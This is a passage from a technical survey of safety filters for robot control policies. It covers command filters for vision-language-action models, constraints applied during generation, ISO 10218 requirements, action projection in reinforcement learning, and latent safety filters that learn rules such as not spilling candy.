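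Finally, the control loop has to run often enough. At 5 cm from the wall, the first filter allows 8 cm per second. If the controller held that command for 0.6 seconds, the gripper would move 4.8 cm and stop 0.2 cm from the wall. Each step of length $\Delta t$ can use up a fraction $\alpha\,\Delta t$ of the remaining margin, so $\alpha\,\Delta t$ must not exceed 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter has to run at least twice per second.

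The filter uses the distance, the speed and the proposed command, not the action code, so a designer can retrain the decoder or replace the whole codebook without changing the speed limit. Even the quarter code causes no difficulty, because the filter checks only the command for the current state. For the same reason, the filter cannot detect whether a correction ruins the task.

### Filters that correct finished commands

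A vision-language-action model is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Most of the tests below use π0.5, a successor to π0.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places a filter called AEGIS after the policy's final output. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates this object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around these points and represents the gripper as a second ellipsoid. Its safety function is the distance from the obstacle to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid, so a positive value means the plane separates the two. Correcting a command takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

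The team also built SafeLIBERO, a benchmark with 32 simulated scenes in which an obstacle stands near the target or in the arm's path. With commands for both movement and rotation, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes, and AEGIS raised this to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. But success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

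Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if perception is accurate and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. But AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the center as outliers, which can cut off part of a real object. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to such perception errors and to the rest of the arm, which AEGIS does not protect.

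A later experiment suggests that collisions have causes besides perception errors. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. In one comparison, the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion from the simulator. Collisions still occurred in 21.9% of episodes when the filter guarded only the end of the arm, and in 14.4% when it used all five ellipsoids. Several departures from the theory could explain the remaining collisions. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, the filter only approximates how each link will move, and the robot holds each command for a full control step. If the filter finds no feasible correction, the robot executes the policy's original command. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

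AEGIS fits an ellipsoid to the obstacle once, at the start of an episode. To follow a moving hazard, Agarwal's filter tracks points on it from frame to frame and shifts the ellipsoid every five control steps. Across six patterns of motion, including one in which the hazard stood still, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, while task success hardly changed. The share that succeeded without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. The benchmark counts any disturbance of the hazard by more than 1 mm as a collision. The share of episodes in which the robot actually touched the hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

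Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found that a few of π0.5's attention heads, the parts of the network that weight different regions of the image, focus on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads one of these heads at every step, exempts the object in focus and treats all others as obstacles. It exempts nothing if no object stands out clearly, and triggers an emergency stop if no safe command exists. Each cycle takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 commands per second.

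With moving obstacles, the collision rate averaged 76.3% without a filter, 70.8% with a filter that located the obstacle only at the start, and 26.9% with KNOWS. With stationary obstacles, the filter that located the obstacle once had a lower collision rate than KNOWS (20.8% compared with 27.4%), but it had the advantage of exact object outlines from the simulator.

A command filter is attractive because it is independent of the policy. KNOWS is less independent, because it uses a signal from a head inside the policy to determine which object the gripper may touch. If that head focused on a person's hand, the filter would stop protecting the hand. Park and colleagues chose the head using four episodes from one group of tasks, so a designer who retrained the policy would need to check that the same head still works.

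None of these three filters accounts for what the robot is holding, though a full cup or a long knife can reach well beyond the gripper's ellipsoid. *VLPSA* (2026) proposes a barrier filter that covers the whole arm and any object it holds, and gives conditions under which the filter guarantees that neither collides with a moving obstacle.

### Filters that act while commands are being generated

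Like ViPRA, π0.5 uses flow matching, which refines random noise into a block of commands. A filter can also act during this refinement. *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* adds a barrier constraint to the refinement steps and combines the safety values of all commands in the block into one smooth function. After a correction, later steps can adapt the rest of the movement to it, which a filter on finished commands cannot do.

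In more than 150 trials on a real arm, π0 on its own stayed safe in 15% of cases and completed the task in 75%. With an external barrier filter, both rates were 68.2%. With the constraint inside the refinement, π0 stayed safe in 100% of cases and completed the task in 77.4%. The designers had defined the regions in these trials in advance, such as a plane above the table or a sphere, so the 100% safety rate doesn't account for perception errors like those that affected AEGIS. The proof covers only the planned block of commands, so it applies to the arm's actual motion only if the arm follows the plan.

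In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) also constrained the refinement and tested the result on SafeLIBERO. On the tasks that involve picking up different objects, their method avoided collisions in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 74.8% for AEGIS, and completed 85.8% of tasks, compared with 80.3%. But it took 306 steps on average, while AEGIS took 201. In some scenes the average was well above the 300 steps that Hu and colleagues allowed for these tasks, so extra time may explain part of the higher success rate.

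| Filter | Acts on | Test | Collisions or violations, without → with | Task success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Finished commands | SafeLIBERO, stationary obstacles | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| KNOWS | Finished commands | SafeLIBERO, moving obstacles | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Agarwal's filter | Finished commands | Six patterns of hazard motion | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
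| English and colleagues | Generation | SafeLIBERO, one group of tasks | 77.0% → 16.0% | 53.8% → 85.8% |
| Barrier-enhanced flow matching | Generation | Real arm, regions defined in advance | 85.0% → 0% | 75.0% → 77.4% |

The rows are not a ranking, because obstacles, time limits and definitions of a collision differ between them. Every filter except the last still allowed collisions in at least 16% of episodes.

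A filter on finished commands works with any policy, while a constraint on generation requires access to the policy's internal steps. If a code-based robot's decoder used flow matching, a designer could put the constraint inside the decoder. Like the filter, the constraint would still apply to commands, so it would not need to interpret the codes. The barrier methods also need a formula for the safe region. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) proposes a safeguard that needs only yes-or-no judgments about whether a command is feasible, the same kind of information that action mapping uses.

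### What ISO 10218 requires

Industrial robots must also meet safety requirements that apply whatever software controls them. The main international standard is ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers complete applications and work cells, from design and installation to maintenance and disposal.

According to the summary in iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, Part 1 sets requirements for three kinds of stop: an emergency stop triggered by a person, a protective stop triggered by a safety device (for instance, when someone enters a guarded area), and a normal stop that ends ordinary operation. The standard also specifies how well such safety functions must perform and how the robot must detect their failure. It covers mechanical, electromechanical and software limits on motion.

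For robots that share space with people, the standard covers speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. In the first method, the robot slows down or stops before a person gets too close. Suppose someone walks toward the arm at 1.6 meters per second and the robot needs half a second to detect the person and stop. The person covers 80 cm in that time, so the robot must start to react while the gap is larger than 80 cm plus the distance the arm travels. The second method permits contact but limits how hard the robot can press or strike. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the 2025 edition divides robots into two classes, adds a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot, and adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

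IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, reports that the European Union published references to both parts of the standard on September 7, 2026, which made them harmonized standards under the Machinery Directive. If a manufacturer follows a harmonized standard, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

These requirements concern speeds, forces, distances and stops, so a manufacturer could not meet them just by banning action codes. The research filters would probably not meet them either. They rely on neural networks to find obstacles, and Agarwal's filter lets the original command through when it finds no solution, which is hard to reconcile with requirements on failure detection. The filters also forbid all contact, so they cannot limit how hard a robot presses in a task such as wiping a table. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025),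 a survey, concludes that learned models can help specify such limits from language and images, but that classical low-level control still provides the guarantee during contact.

### How corrections disturb a trained policy

A filter can prevent a collision and still cause the task to fail. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish the task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter, and in 21.9% with all five ellipsoids. Corrections create new problems, but much of this increase is unsurprising, since an arm that would have knocked over the obstacle and failed without a filter may now avoid it and still fail.

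Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes pushed the gripper to heights that rarely occur in the policy's training data. The policy then behaved erratically and did not return to the target. Recovery is harder when the policy issues commands in blocks. Suppose it has planned ten movements of 1 cm each toward a cup, and the filter diverts the first three around a bottle. The remaining seven were planned for the original path, and the policy can't respond until it processes a new image.

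*LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, warns that correcting each command separately can overreact to small disturbances and make the arm jitter, so its own filter adjusts a whole block of commands at once. The smallest correction may also leave the robot stuck in front of an obstacle, because going around it would require a much larger change. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) detects blocked movements and generates a route that leaves the original path and later rejoins it. The filter then favors commands that follow this route, while the safety condition remains strict.

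### Why projection hides the difference between codes

If the policy is still learning, a filter also affects what it can learn. In the earlier example, the gripper is 2 cm from the wall and the speed limit is 2 cm per second. If five codes decode to speeds of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 cm per second, the filter reduces the last three to 2. Four of the five codes then produce the same movement, reward and next state, so the policy cannot learn from experience in this state to prefer one of those four over another.

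Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. It can hinder learning even though the robot does the same thing in each case. Suppose the best speed here is 1, because a slower approach makes the next grasp easier. If the policy currently proposes 6, trying 5 or 7 would produce the same result, so nothing would guide it toward 1. The policy may also learn to depend on the filter. If it learns that the 9-cm code works well near the wall, it may choose that code in other places, where the filter permits a higher speed.

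With several command dimensions, projection removes only part of the signal. Suppose the command also contains a sideways speed that the rule does not limit, and the filter changes a proposal of (6, 1) to (2, 1). Changes to the sideways speed still affect the movement, but changes to the forward speed have no effect while it stays above 2. In general, when the safe set is convex, projection removes the signal about changes perpendicular to the edge of the set. At a corner where two limits meet, it can remove the signal in both directions.

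### Filter in the environment or in the policy

A learning algorithm can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first case, the policy proposes a command, the filter may change it in a way the algorithm doesn't know, and the algorithm receives a reward. In the second, the algorithm knows the correction formula and uses its gradient to update the network.

Markgraf and colleagues first show that the best achievable return is the same whether the correction is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both cases, the state leads to a proposal, the proposal to a corrected command, and the corrected command to a reward and a next state. The best policies therefore perform equally well, but one may be harder to find through training.

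The difference appears in actor-critic algorithms, in which one network, the critic, estimates the future reward $q$ and the policy follows the slope of this estimate. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the filter's output for proposal $a$. With the filter in the environment, the critic evaluates proposals. Since all proposals with the same correction have the same value, a perfect critic is flat in that direction:

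$$q(s,a_1) = q(s,a_2) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \Phi(s,a_1) = \Phi(s,a_2).$$

With the filter in the policy, the critic evaluates only corrected commands, and the update contains the product

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\;\nabla_{\Phi}\, q(s,\Phi),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. In the wall example, $\Phi = \min(a, 2)$, which has a slope of zero for every proposal above 2. The whole product is then zero, however accurate the critic is.

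The second problem is usually worse because the filter's slope comes from an exact formula and stays at zero. A critic is a learned approximation, so it rarely becomes perfectly flat, and its remaining slope may be enough to guide the policy.

This distinction applies to deterministic policies, which propose one command per state. Other algorithms draw commands at random, estimate only the value of each state, and make commands that did better than expected more likely. Markgraf and colleagues prove that for these algorithms, both treatments of the filter give identical updates from the same starting point.

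There are remedies for both treatments. With the filter in the environment, designers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a - \Phi(s,a)\rVert^2.$$

With $w = 0.5$, proposals of 3, 6 and 9 cm per second at the wall incur penalties of 0.5, 8 and 24.5, so training again favors slower proposals. The penalty also enters the estimate of future reward, so it discourages movements that lead to corrections later. But the penalty changes the goal, and a large $w$ can make the policy avoid useful commands near the limit.

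When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot repair the zero slope. Earlier work instead added the squared correction to the training loss. This pulls unsafe proposals only to the edge of the safe set and does not account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the total future penalty from the original proposal. Training the policy on the difference between the two critics can move its proposals into the interior of the safe set.

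They tested these methods on balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a drone, steering a point around obstacles, and controlling a building's temperature at low electricity cost. For each method, they trained seven policies with TD3, which uses deterministic policies, and seven with A2C, which uses stochastic ones.

Without remedies, TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment on every task except the pendulum, where placing the filter in the policy had a slight advantage. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. Both remedies for placing the filter in the policy improved results on all four tasks, and the better of the two always matched or exceeded the results of placing the filter in the environment with penalties. The second critic worked better on the pendulum, the drone and the building, while the simpler loss worked better on the obstacle course, where the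 best commands lie on the edge of the safe set. A2C gave the same results with either filter placement, which agrees with the proof. Penalties helped A2C on three tasks and slightly hurt it on the obstacle course, which fits the earlier evidence that a penalty is less useful when the best route runs close to forbidden actions.

Training with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long, because the algorithm has to differentiate an optimization problem at every update. The comparison between remedies also uses the best of four values of $w$ for each method, so a designer who cannot run such a search may get worse results. On the pendulum, for example, large penalties in the reward sharply reduced performance.

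None of these experiments used codes, but the analysis extends to them. If the policy outputs a continuous code $z$ and a decoder $d$ turns it into a command, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\Phi(s,d(s,z))}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial z}.$$

The update of the code therefore loses the same information where the filter's slope is zero, and it loses more if the decoder reacts weakly to some parts of the code. When codes come from a list, the derivative with respect to the code does not exist, so the natural choice is to treat the decoder and the filter as part of the environment. The penalty should then measure the distance between the proposed and executed commands, because distances between codebook entries may not be meaningful.

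### Which action to store for training

Many algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. When a filter intervenes, the algorithm could store any of three actions for that step. For example, at 2 cm from the wall, the policy might choose entry 5, the decoder might propose 6 cm per second, and the robot might execute 2 cm per second.

Storing the code is right for a critic that evaluates codes, as long as the decoder and the filter stay the same. The record then links entry 5 in this state to its result. If the designer halves $\alpha$, the filter will allow only 1 cm per second here, and the record will no longer describe what entry 5 does. Retraining the decoder also makes the record out of date, as with action mapping.

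A record of the executed command describes what physically happened, so it stays correct when the software above the motors changes. A critic for a filter inside the policy needs these records. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the critic's training targets must then use corrected commands for the next step as well. But the policy chooses among codes, and there may be no code that decodes to exactly the corrected command, such as 2 cm per second, in the current state. SAFER's decoder can convert any command back into a code, whereas a codebook usually cannot.

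Algorithms that learn from the probability of a random choice must record the choice the policy made, because with only the executed command they could credit an action the policy never selected. The update that Markgraf and colleagues give for a projected policy multiplies the value of the executed command by the gradient of the log-probability of the original proposal. For a policy that selects codes, the corresponding probability is that of the code.

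The proposed command is useful mainly alongside the executed one, because the difference between them gives the penalty and shows how often the filter intervenes. A model of the robot's physics trained on the proposed command alone can learn the wrong relationship, such as that a command of 6 cm per second moves the gripper at 2 cm per second.

| Stored action | Suitable for | Becomes wrong or misleading when |
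|---|---|---|
| Code | A critic over codes; updates based on the policy's probabilities | The decoder or the filter changes |
| Proposed command | Penalties, together with the executed command | A physical model treats it as what the robot did |
| Executed command | A critic over corrected commands; a model of the robot's physics | The algorithm treats it as the policy's own choice |

Storing all three takes little memory, and noting the decoder and filter versions lets the designer discard outdated records later. If the codes were learned from video, the inverse model can infer a code from a recording of the robot's movement. After a correction, that code describes the executed movement at 2 cm per second and may differ from entry 5. It could be a convenient label for imitating corrected movements, but it would be the wrong label for an algorithm that needs the policy's original choice.

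## Can a rule about outcomes, such as not spilling, be stated in either space?

A barrier filter needs a formula for danger, such as the distance to a wall. Many household rules have no such formula. "Do not spill the bag" forbids a result, and whether a movement causes a spill depends on what the robot is holding and how.

Suppose a robot grips an open bag of candy and receives a command to raise its gripper 5 cm in a fifth of a second. If it holds the bag near the opening, the candy stays inside. If it holds the closed end, the bag turns upside down and empties. The command is the same, so no fixed list of forbidden commands can express the rule against spilling. A fixed ban on codes fails for the same reason, even if every code decodes to a single command. A spill can also result from a series of movements that would each be harmless alone.

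The definitions from the wall example still apply in principle. Let $F$ be the set of failed states, in which candy is on the table. A command is safe in state $s$ if it leads to a state from which the robot can still stay out of $F$ forever. These commands form $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, and the codes that the decoder maps to them form $Z_{\text{safe}}(s)$. The rule therefore has an exact form in either space, but nobody can write it down, because that would require the position of every piece of candy and an accurate model of a crumpling bag. Recognizing a spill in a photograph is easy by comparison. A designer can therefore state the rule in terms of outcomes and let software work out which commands lead to them, so that the robot can enforce the rule on its commands or codes.

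### From labeled spills to a filter on commands

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter for a Franka arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. Their "latent safety filter", described in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, has four parts.

The first is a world model. An encoder turns the images from two cameras into a latent state, written $y$ here because $z$ already stands for a code. A transition function $f$ predicts the next latent state from the current one and a command $a$. The team trained the model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the robot picking up the bag without a spill, and 150 of it spilling candy. The spill recordings are necessary because the filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict.

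The second part is a classifier of failed latent states. The researchers marked the images in which candy had visibly fallen out, and trained a small network $\ell(y)$ to be negative for those images and positive for the rest. The designer states the rule only in this part.

The classifier reacts only after a spill, so the third part, a value function, looks ahead. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure:

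$$V(y) = \min\Big\{\ell(y),\ \max_a V\big(f(y,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will encounter from that state onward if it always acts as safely as possible. Suppose a bag can be in four states, including "swinging" and "upside down". A gentle movement brings a swinging bag back to rest, but every command leads to a spill if the bag is upside down.

| State of the bag | Classifier's margin $\ell$ | Value $V$ |
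|---|---|---|
| At rest | 1 | 1 |
| Swinging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Upside down, candy still inside | 0.3 | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | −1 |

The classifier accepts the upside-down bag because nothing has fallen out yet. The value function rejects it because the spill is already unavoidable.

The latent states are far too large for an exact solution, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model, without any new movements on the real robot. To make the learning converge, they add a discount factor $\gamma$:

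$$V(y) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(y) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(y),\ \max_a V\big(f(y,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Because of discounting, a state that is certain to lead to failure can be classed as safe if the failure is far enough away. In the example, suppose the bag stays upside down for $n$ steps before the candy falls out. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the state's value is $0.3 - 1.3 \times 0.9^n$, which is negative for up to 13 steps and positive from 14 steps on.

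The fourth part is a safe policy, which the system trains together with the value function to pick the command with the highest predicted value. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed command would lead to. If that state's value is above a threshold $\epsilon$, the robot executes the command. Otherwise, it executes the safe policy's command for that step. The threshold on the real arm was 0.3 rather than zero, to allow for errors and delays.

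### Results with blocks and candy

The team first tested the method on a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. The filter, which used camera images and the car's heading, classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a filter that had the car's true position and dynamics. In another test, the world model's training data contained no right turns. The filter then rejected states in which only a right turn could avoid the obstacle, because right turns were not an option in the world model.

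In a simulated manipulation task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against collisions would have forbidden permitted contact. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier did not react until step 28, when they had fallen.

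The table compares the filter with a risk critic, which estimates the discounted probability of failure and switches to a safer policy when that estimate exceeds a limit. Each row covers 50 starting positions.

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a penalty for falls | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
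| Risk critic, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter prevented 8 of the policy's 18 failures without ending any episode early. This is a useful improvement, but the robot still topples something in one attempt out of five, so it needs supervision.

For the bag, the researchers deliberately trained a weak policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by the closed end with the opening sealed, so nothing fell out. With an open bag and no filter, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs, often about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs. Three of those spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the contents. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

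The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colors and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, although with one of them it began to intervene before the candy fell. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represents the new bags as similar, while the transition function was trained without data on how these stiffer bags move. They claim no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

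### Smoother corrections

Switching to the safe policy can prevent a spill but also prevent the robot from completing the task, for instance by never letting it lift the bag. A control barrier function would instead make the smallest correction that prevents the spill, which requires a value that changes gradually from one command to the next. But a classifier assigns nearly the same high margin to everything that isn't a spill, so the value function also rates most commands alike until just before a spill.

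Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, relate the steepness of the two functions. Let $L_\ell$, $L_V$ and $L_f$ be the largest slopes of the classifier, the value function and the dynamics. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1.05$, the value function is at most 1.8 times as steep as the classifier. The paper concludes that a smooth value function requires a smooth classifier, but the inequality proves only that a smooth classifier is sufficient. The condition on $L_f$ can also fail during contact, since a tiny difference in position can determine whether the gripper strikes a block.

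Their method, LatentCBF, adds a penalty on the classifier's slope during training and still needs only yes-or-no labels. It also changes the data for the critic $Q(y,a)$, which estimates the value after command $a$. Earlier training used only the safe policy's commands, so the critic was unreliable for the commands that an ordinary policy proposes. LatentCBF mixes in commands from that policy. The filter then executes the command closest to the proposal that satisfies

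$$Q(y,a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(Q(y,a_{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon\big),$$

where $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe policy's command. If that command has a value of 0.5, and $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, any command with a value of at least 0.3 is acceptable.

On a real Franka arm, 80% of attempts succeeded without a violation, compared with 38% for a filter that switches. However, this approach is less independent of the policy, because a critic trained on one policy's commands may be less accurate for another policy.

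### Rules that a user gives as an image or a sentence

A latent safety filter learns one rule, and a new rule requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply an image of the unwanted result while the robot is in use. A small network, the projector, converts latent states into vectors whose similarity reflects how close two situations are to the same failure. A state counts as failed if its vector is similar enough to that of the user's image. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden one, so a single value function covers many rules.

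Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold for "similar enough" from examples. The designer collects $N$ pairs of images that a user considers the same failure and sorts them from most to least similar. To recognize at least 90% of such pairs, the system sets the threshold at the similarity of pair number $0.9(N+1)$, rounded up (for example, the 90th of 99 pairs). This guarantee covers only the comparison of images. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned value function and assume that its errors are small, so the 90% does not bound how often the robot fails.

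In one test, a Franka arm using the filter swept chocolates across a table while avoiding a region shown in an image. In 30 replayed sweeps, fewer than 2% of states had the chocolates closer to the forbidden arrangement than the threshold allowed. When the forbidden region lay between two regions that had separate filters, the shared filter detected the danger but the separate filters did not. In a simulated car test, average accuracy on safe and unsafe states was 94% with the projector and 76% without it.

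The filter works only with images from the world model's training data, and the projector was trained on labels for the chocolates' positions. A still image also cannot express a rule about speed or force.

A rule is easier to specify with a sentence than with an image. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested rules such as "avoid the milk box" in simulation. The robot either moved a block to a goal or wiped dirt off a table, with 50 scenes per task. The controller did not account for the rule. In each cell, the first figure is task success (for wiping, the share of dirt removed) and the second is the share of episodes with a collision.

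| Task | No filter | Filter with true object positions | Filter with camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 100% / 76% | 60% / 46% | 40% / 46% |
| Wiping | 62% / 84% | 9% / 48% | 6% / 72% |

With camera images, the filtered robot did almost no wiping and still had collisions in 72% of episodes. Even with true positions, about half the episodes in both tasks had a collision, so perception was not the only problem. The filter did better on a task where the rule specified the next block to grasp. With camera images and three blocks to stack, the robot grasped at least one block and never a wrong one in 80% of episodes, and completed the stack in 52%. The unfiltered controller achieved neither in any episode.

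The sentence influenced the filter. In the block-moving task, when the controller steered the arm toward one object at a time, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and an unnamed one in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished named objects from unnamed ones.

These rules only specify which object to avoid. The simulator measured the distance to that object and supplied the failure labels. A rule about spilling would need something that can detect spills from a description, and current vision-language models are not reliable enough for that. On 500 images of a simulated arm, half of which showed a disturbed object, the most accurate of eleven models classified 75.8% of the images correctly but detected only 56.4% of the failures. Another model detected 85.6% of the failures but also flagged 64% of the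 harmless images.

### One filter for several robots

Many policies output gripper movements so that different robots can use the same policy. The same gripper movement can swing one robot's elbow into a shelf but not another's, because their arms have different joints and lengths. A shared latent action code has the same problem, since a code learned from video of human hands contains no information about where a particular robot's elbow will go.

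*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained one filter for several two-armed robots. The filter's latent state has a separate part for each link of the arms, containing the link's position, speed and relation to nearby surfaces. The safe policy outputs changes in joint angles rather than gripper movements, so it can move the elbow away from an obstacle.

In simulations with five robots and five tasks, the controller collided with an added obstacle in 64.1% of episodes without the filter. The filter reduced this to 39.8% on robots in its training data and 49.8% on robots it had never controlled. Task success fell from 32.2% to 23.7% and 29.4%, respectively. But when a robot called Piper was left out of training, the filter raised its collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%. One pass through the networks took 73 milliseconds, and the robot needs a command every 40 milliseconds, so the filter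 would be too slow for a real robot on that hardware.

### When the latent state leaves out the danger

All these filters depend on the latent state containing whatever makes a situation dangerous. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested two cases in which that information was missing.

In one experiment, a Franka arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. An ordinary camera shows melting but not temperature, and the filter using only this camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an additional infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time.

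In the other, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera clearly showed a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle held rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the command sequences that caused spills. A model that also received data from a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

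A designer could miss the wax problem by looking only at accuracy. A simple classifier on the camera's latent states labeled 87% of wax images correctly, mainly because most of them were safe. Kim and colleagues instead estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the safety label, $X$ is the observation and $H$ is entropy. The result was 0.22 for the ordinary camera and 0.80 for the infrared one. These are lower bounds that depend on the classifier, so a low figure could also mean that the classifier failed to extract information that was present. For rice, the ordinary camera scored 0.96, because the measure concerns only the current image. It does not reveal a failure to predict.

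For the wax, the team trained a world model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct both those and the infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still could not measure the temperature, and it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera. The extra training improved what the filter did when it intervened but not its timing.

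For the rice, they used conformal prediction to set the threshold at which the robot abandons a pour. They collected 50 spills and chose a threshold that would have missed about 12% of them. If later pours resemble the collected ones, the threshold should also miss about 12% of later spills on average.

| Sensors | Threshold for the predicted spill probability | Full bottle: poured | Empty bottle: poured |
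|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Both versions came close to the 12% target with a full bottle, but the camera-only version did so by refusing almost every pour, including 82% of the harmless ones. Calibration can therefore limit accidents despite a poor predictor, but it can't help the predictor distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. Stricter limits also require more recorded spills. With 50 spills, this kind of bound can't go below about 2% without banning every pour, and a 1% bound requires at least 99 spills.

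### Why recognizing danger is not enough to choose a safe action

A robot can respond to danger by sampling several commands from its policy and executing one that a predictor rates as safe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested what this requires. At each decision in a simulated task, the policy π0.5 generated a block of commands. A block was unsafe if it pushed another object more than 5 mm, pressed too hard, tilted a carried object too far or made the arm hit itself. If so, a filter compared it with 15 alternatives from the same policy.

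The first predictor was the simulator itself, which predicts the simulated robot's behavior exactly. On one group of tasks, it raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0%. Bolla then trained critics to predict the danger of each block and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a critic scores a random unsafe block as more dangerous than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect critic gets 1. The critics scored between 0.78 and 0.86 over all situations, but between 0.55 and 0.56 among the 16 blocks available in a single situation.

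A made-up example shows how both results are possible. Beside a bottle, 12 of 16 blocks are unsafe, and in open space 1 of 16 is. A critic that ignores the blocks scores every block beside the bottle 0.9 for danger and every block in open space 0.1. Its AUROC across both situations is 0.86, although within each situation it does no better than chance. One of the real critics received no information about the blocks and also scored 0.86, as high as any of the others.

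Choosing a safe action also requires more precise information than detecting an unsafe one. When Bolla shifted the object positions by a median of 2.35 mm, the simulator still detected unsafe proposals with an AUROC of 0.95. But it found a safe alternative in only 61% of the cases where one existed, compared with 100% with exact positions and 28% by guessing.

These results may not generalize far, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe blocks, which gave the critics few chances to learn the difference, and all the data came from one policy. Choosing among the policy's own proposals may also matter less than it seems. In one group of tasks, all 64 samples were unsafe in 43% of the cases where the first proposal was unsafe. A filter that skipped the ranking and tried only two fixed movements, a small lift and a small lift away from the nearest object,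 came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's safety on the two groups of tasks. It still used the exact simulator to check whether these movements would help.

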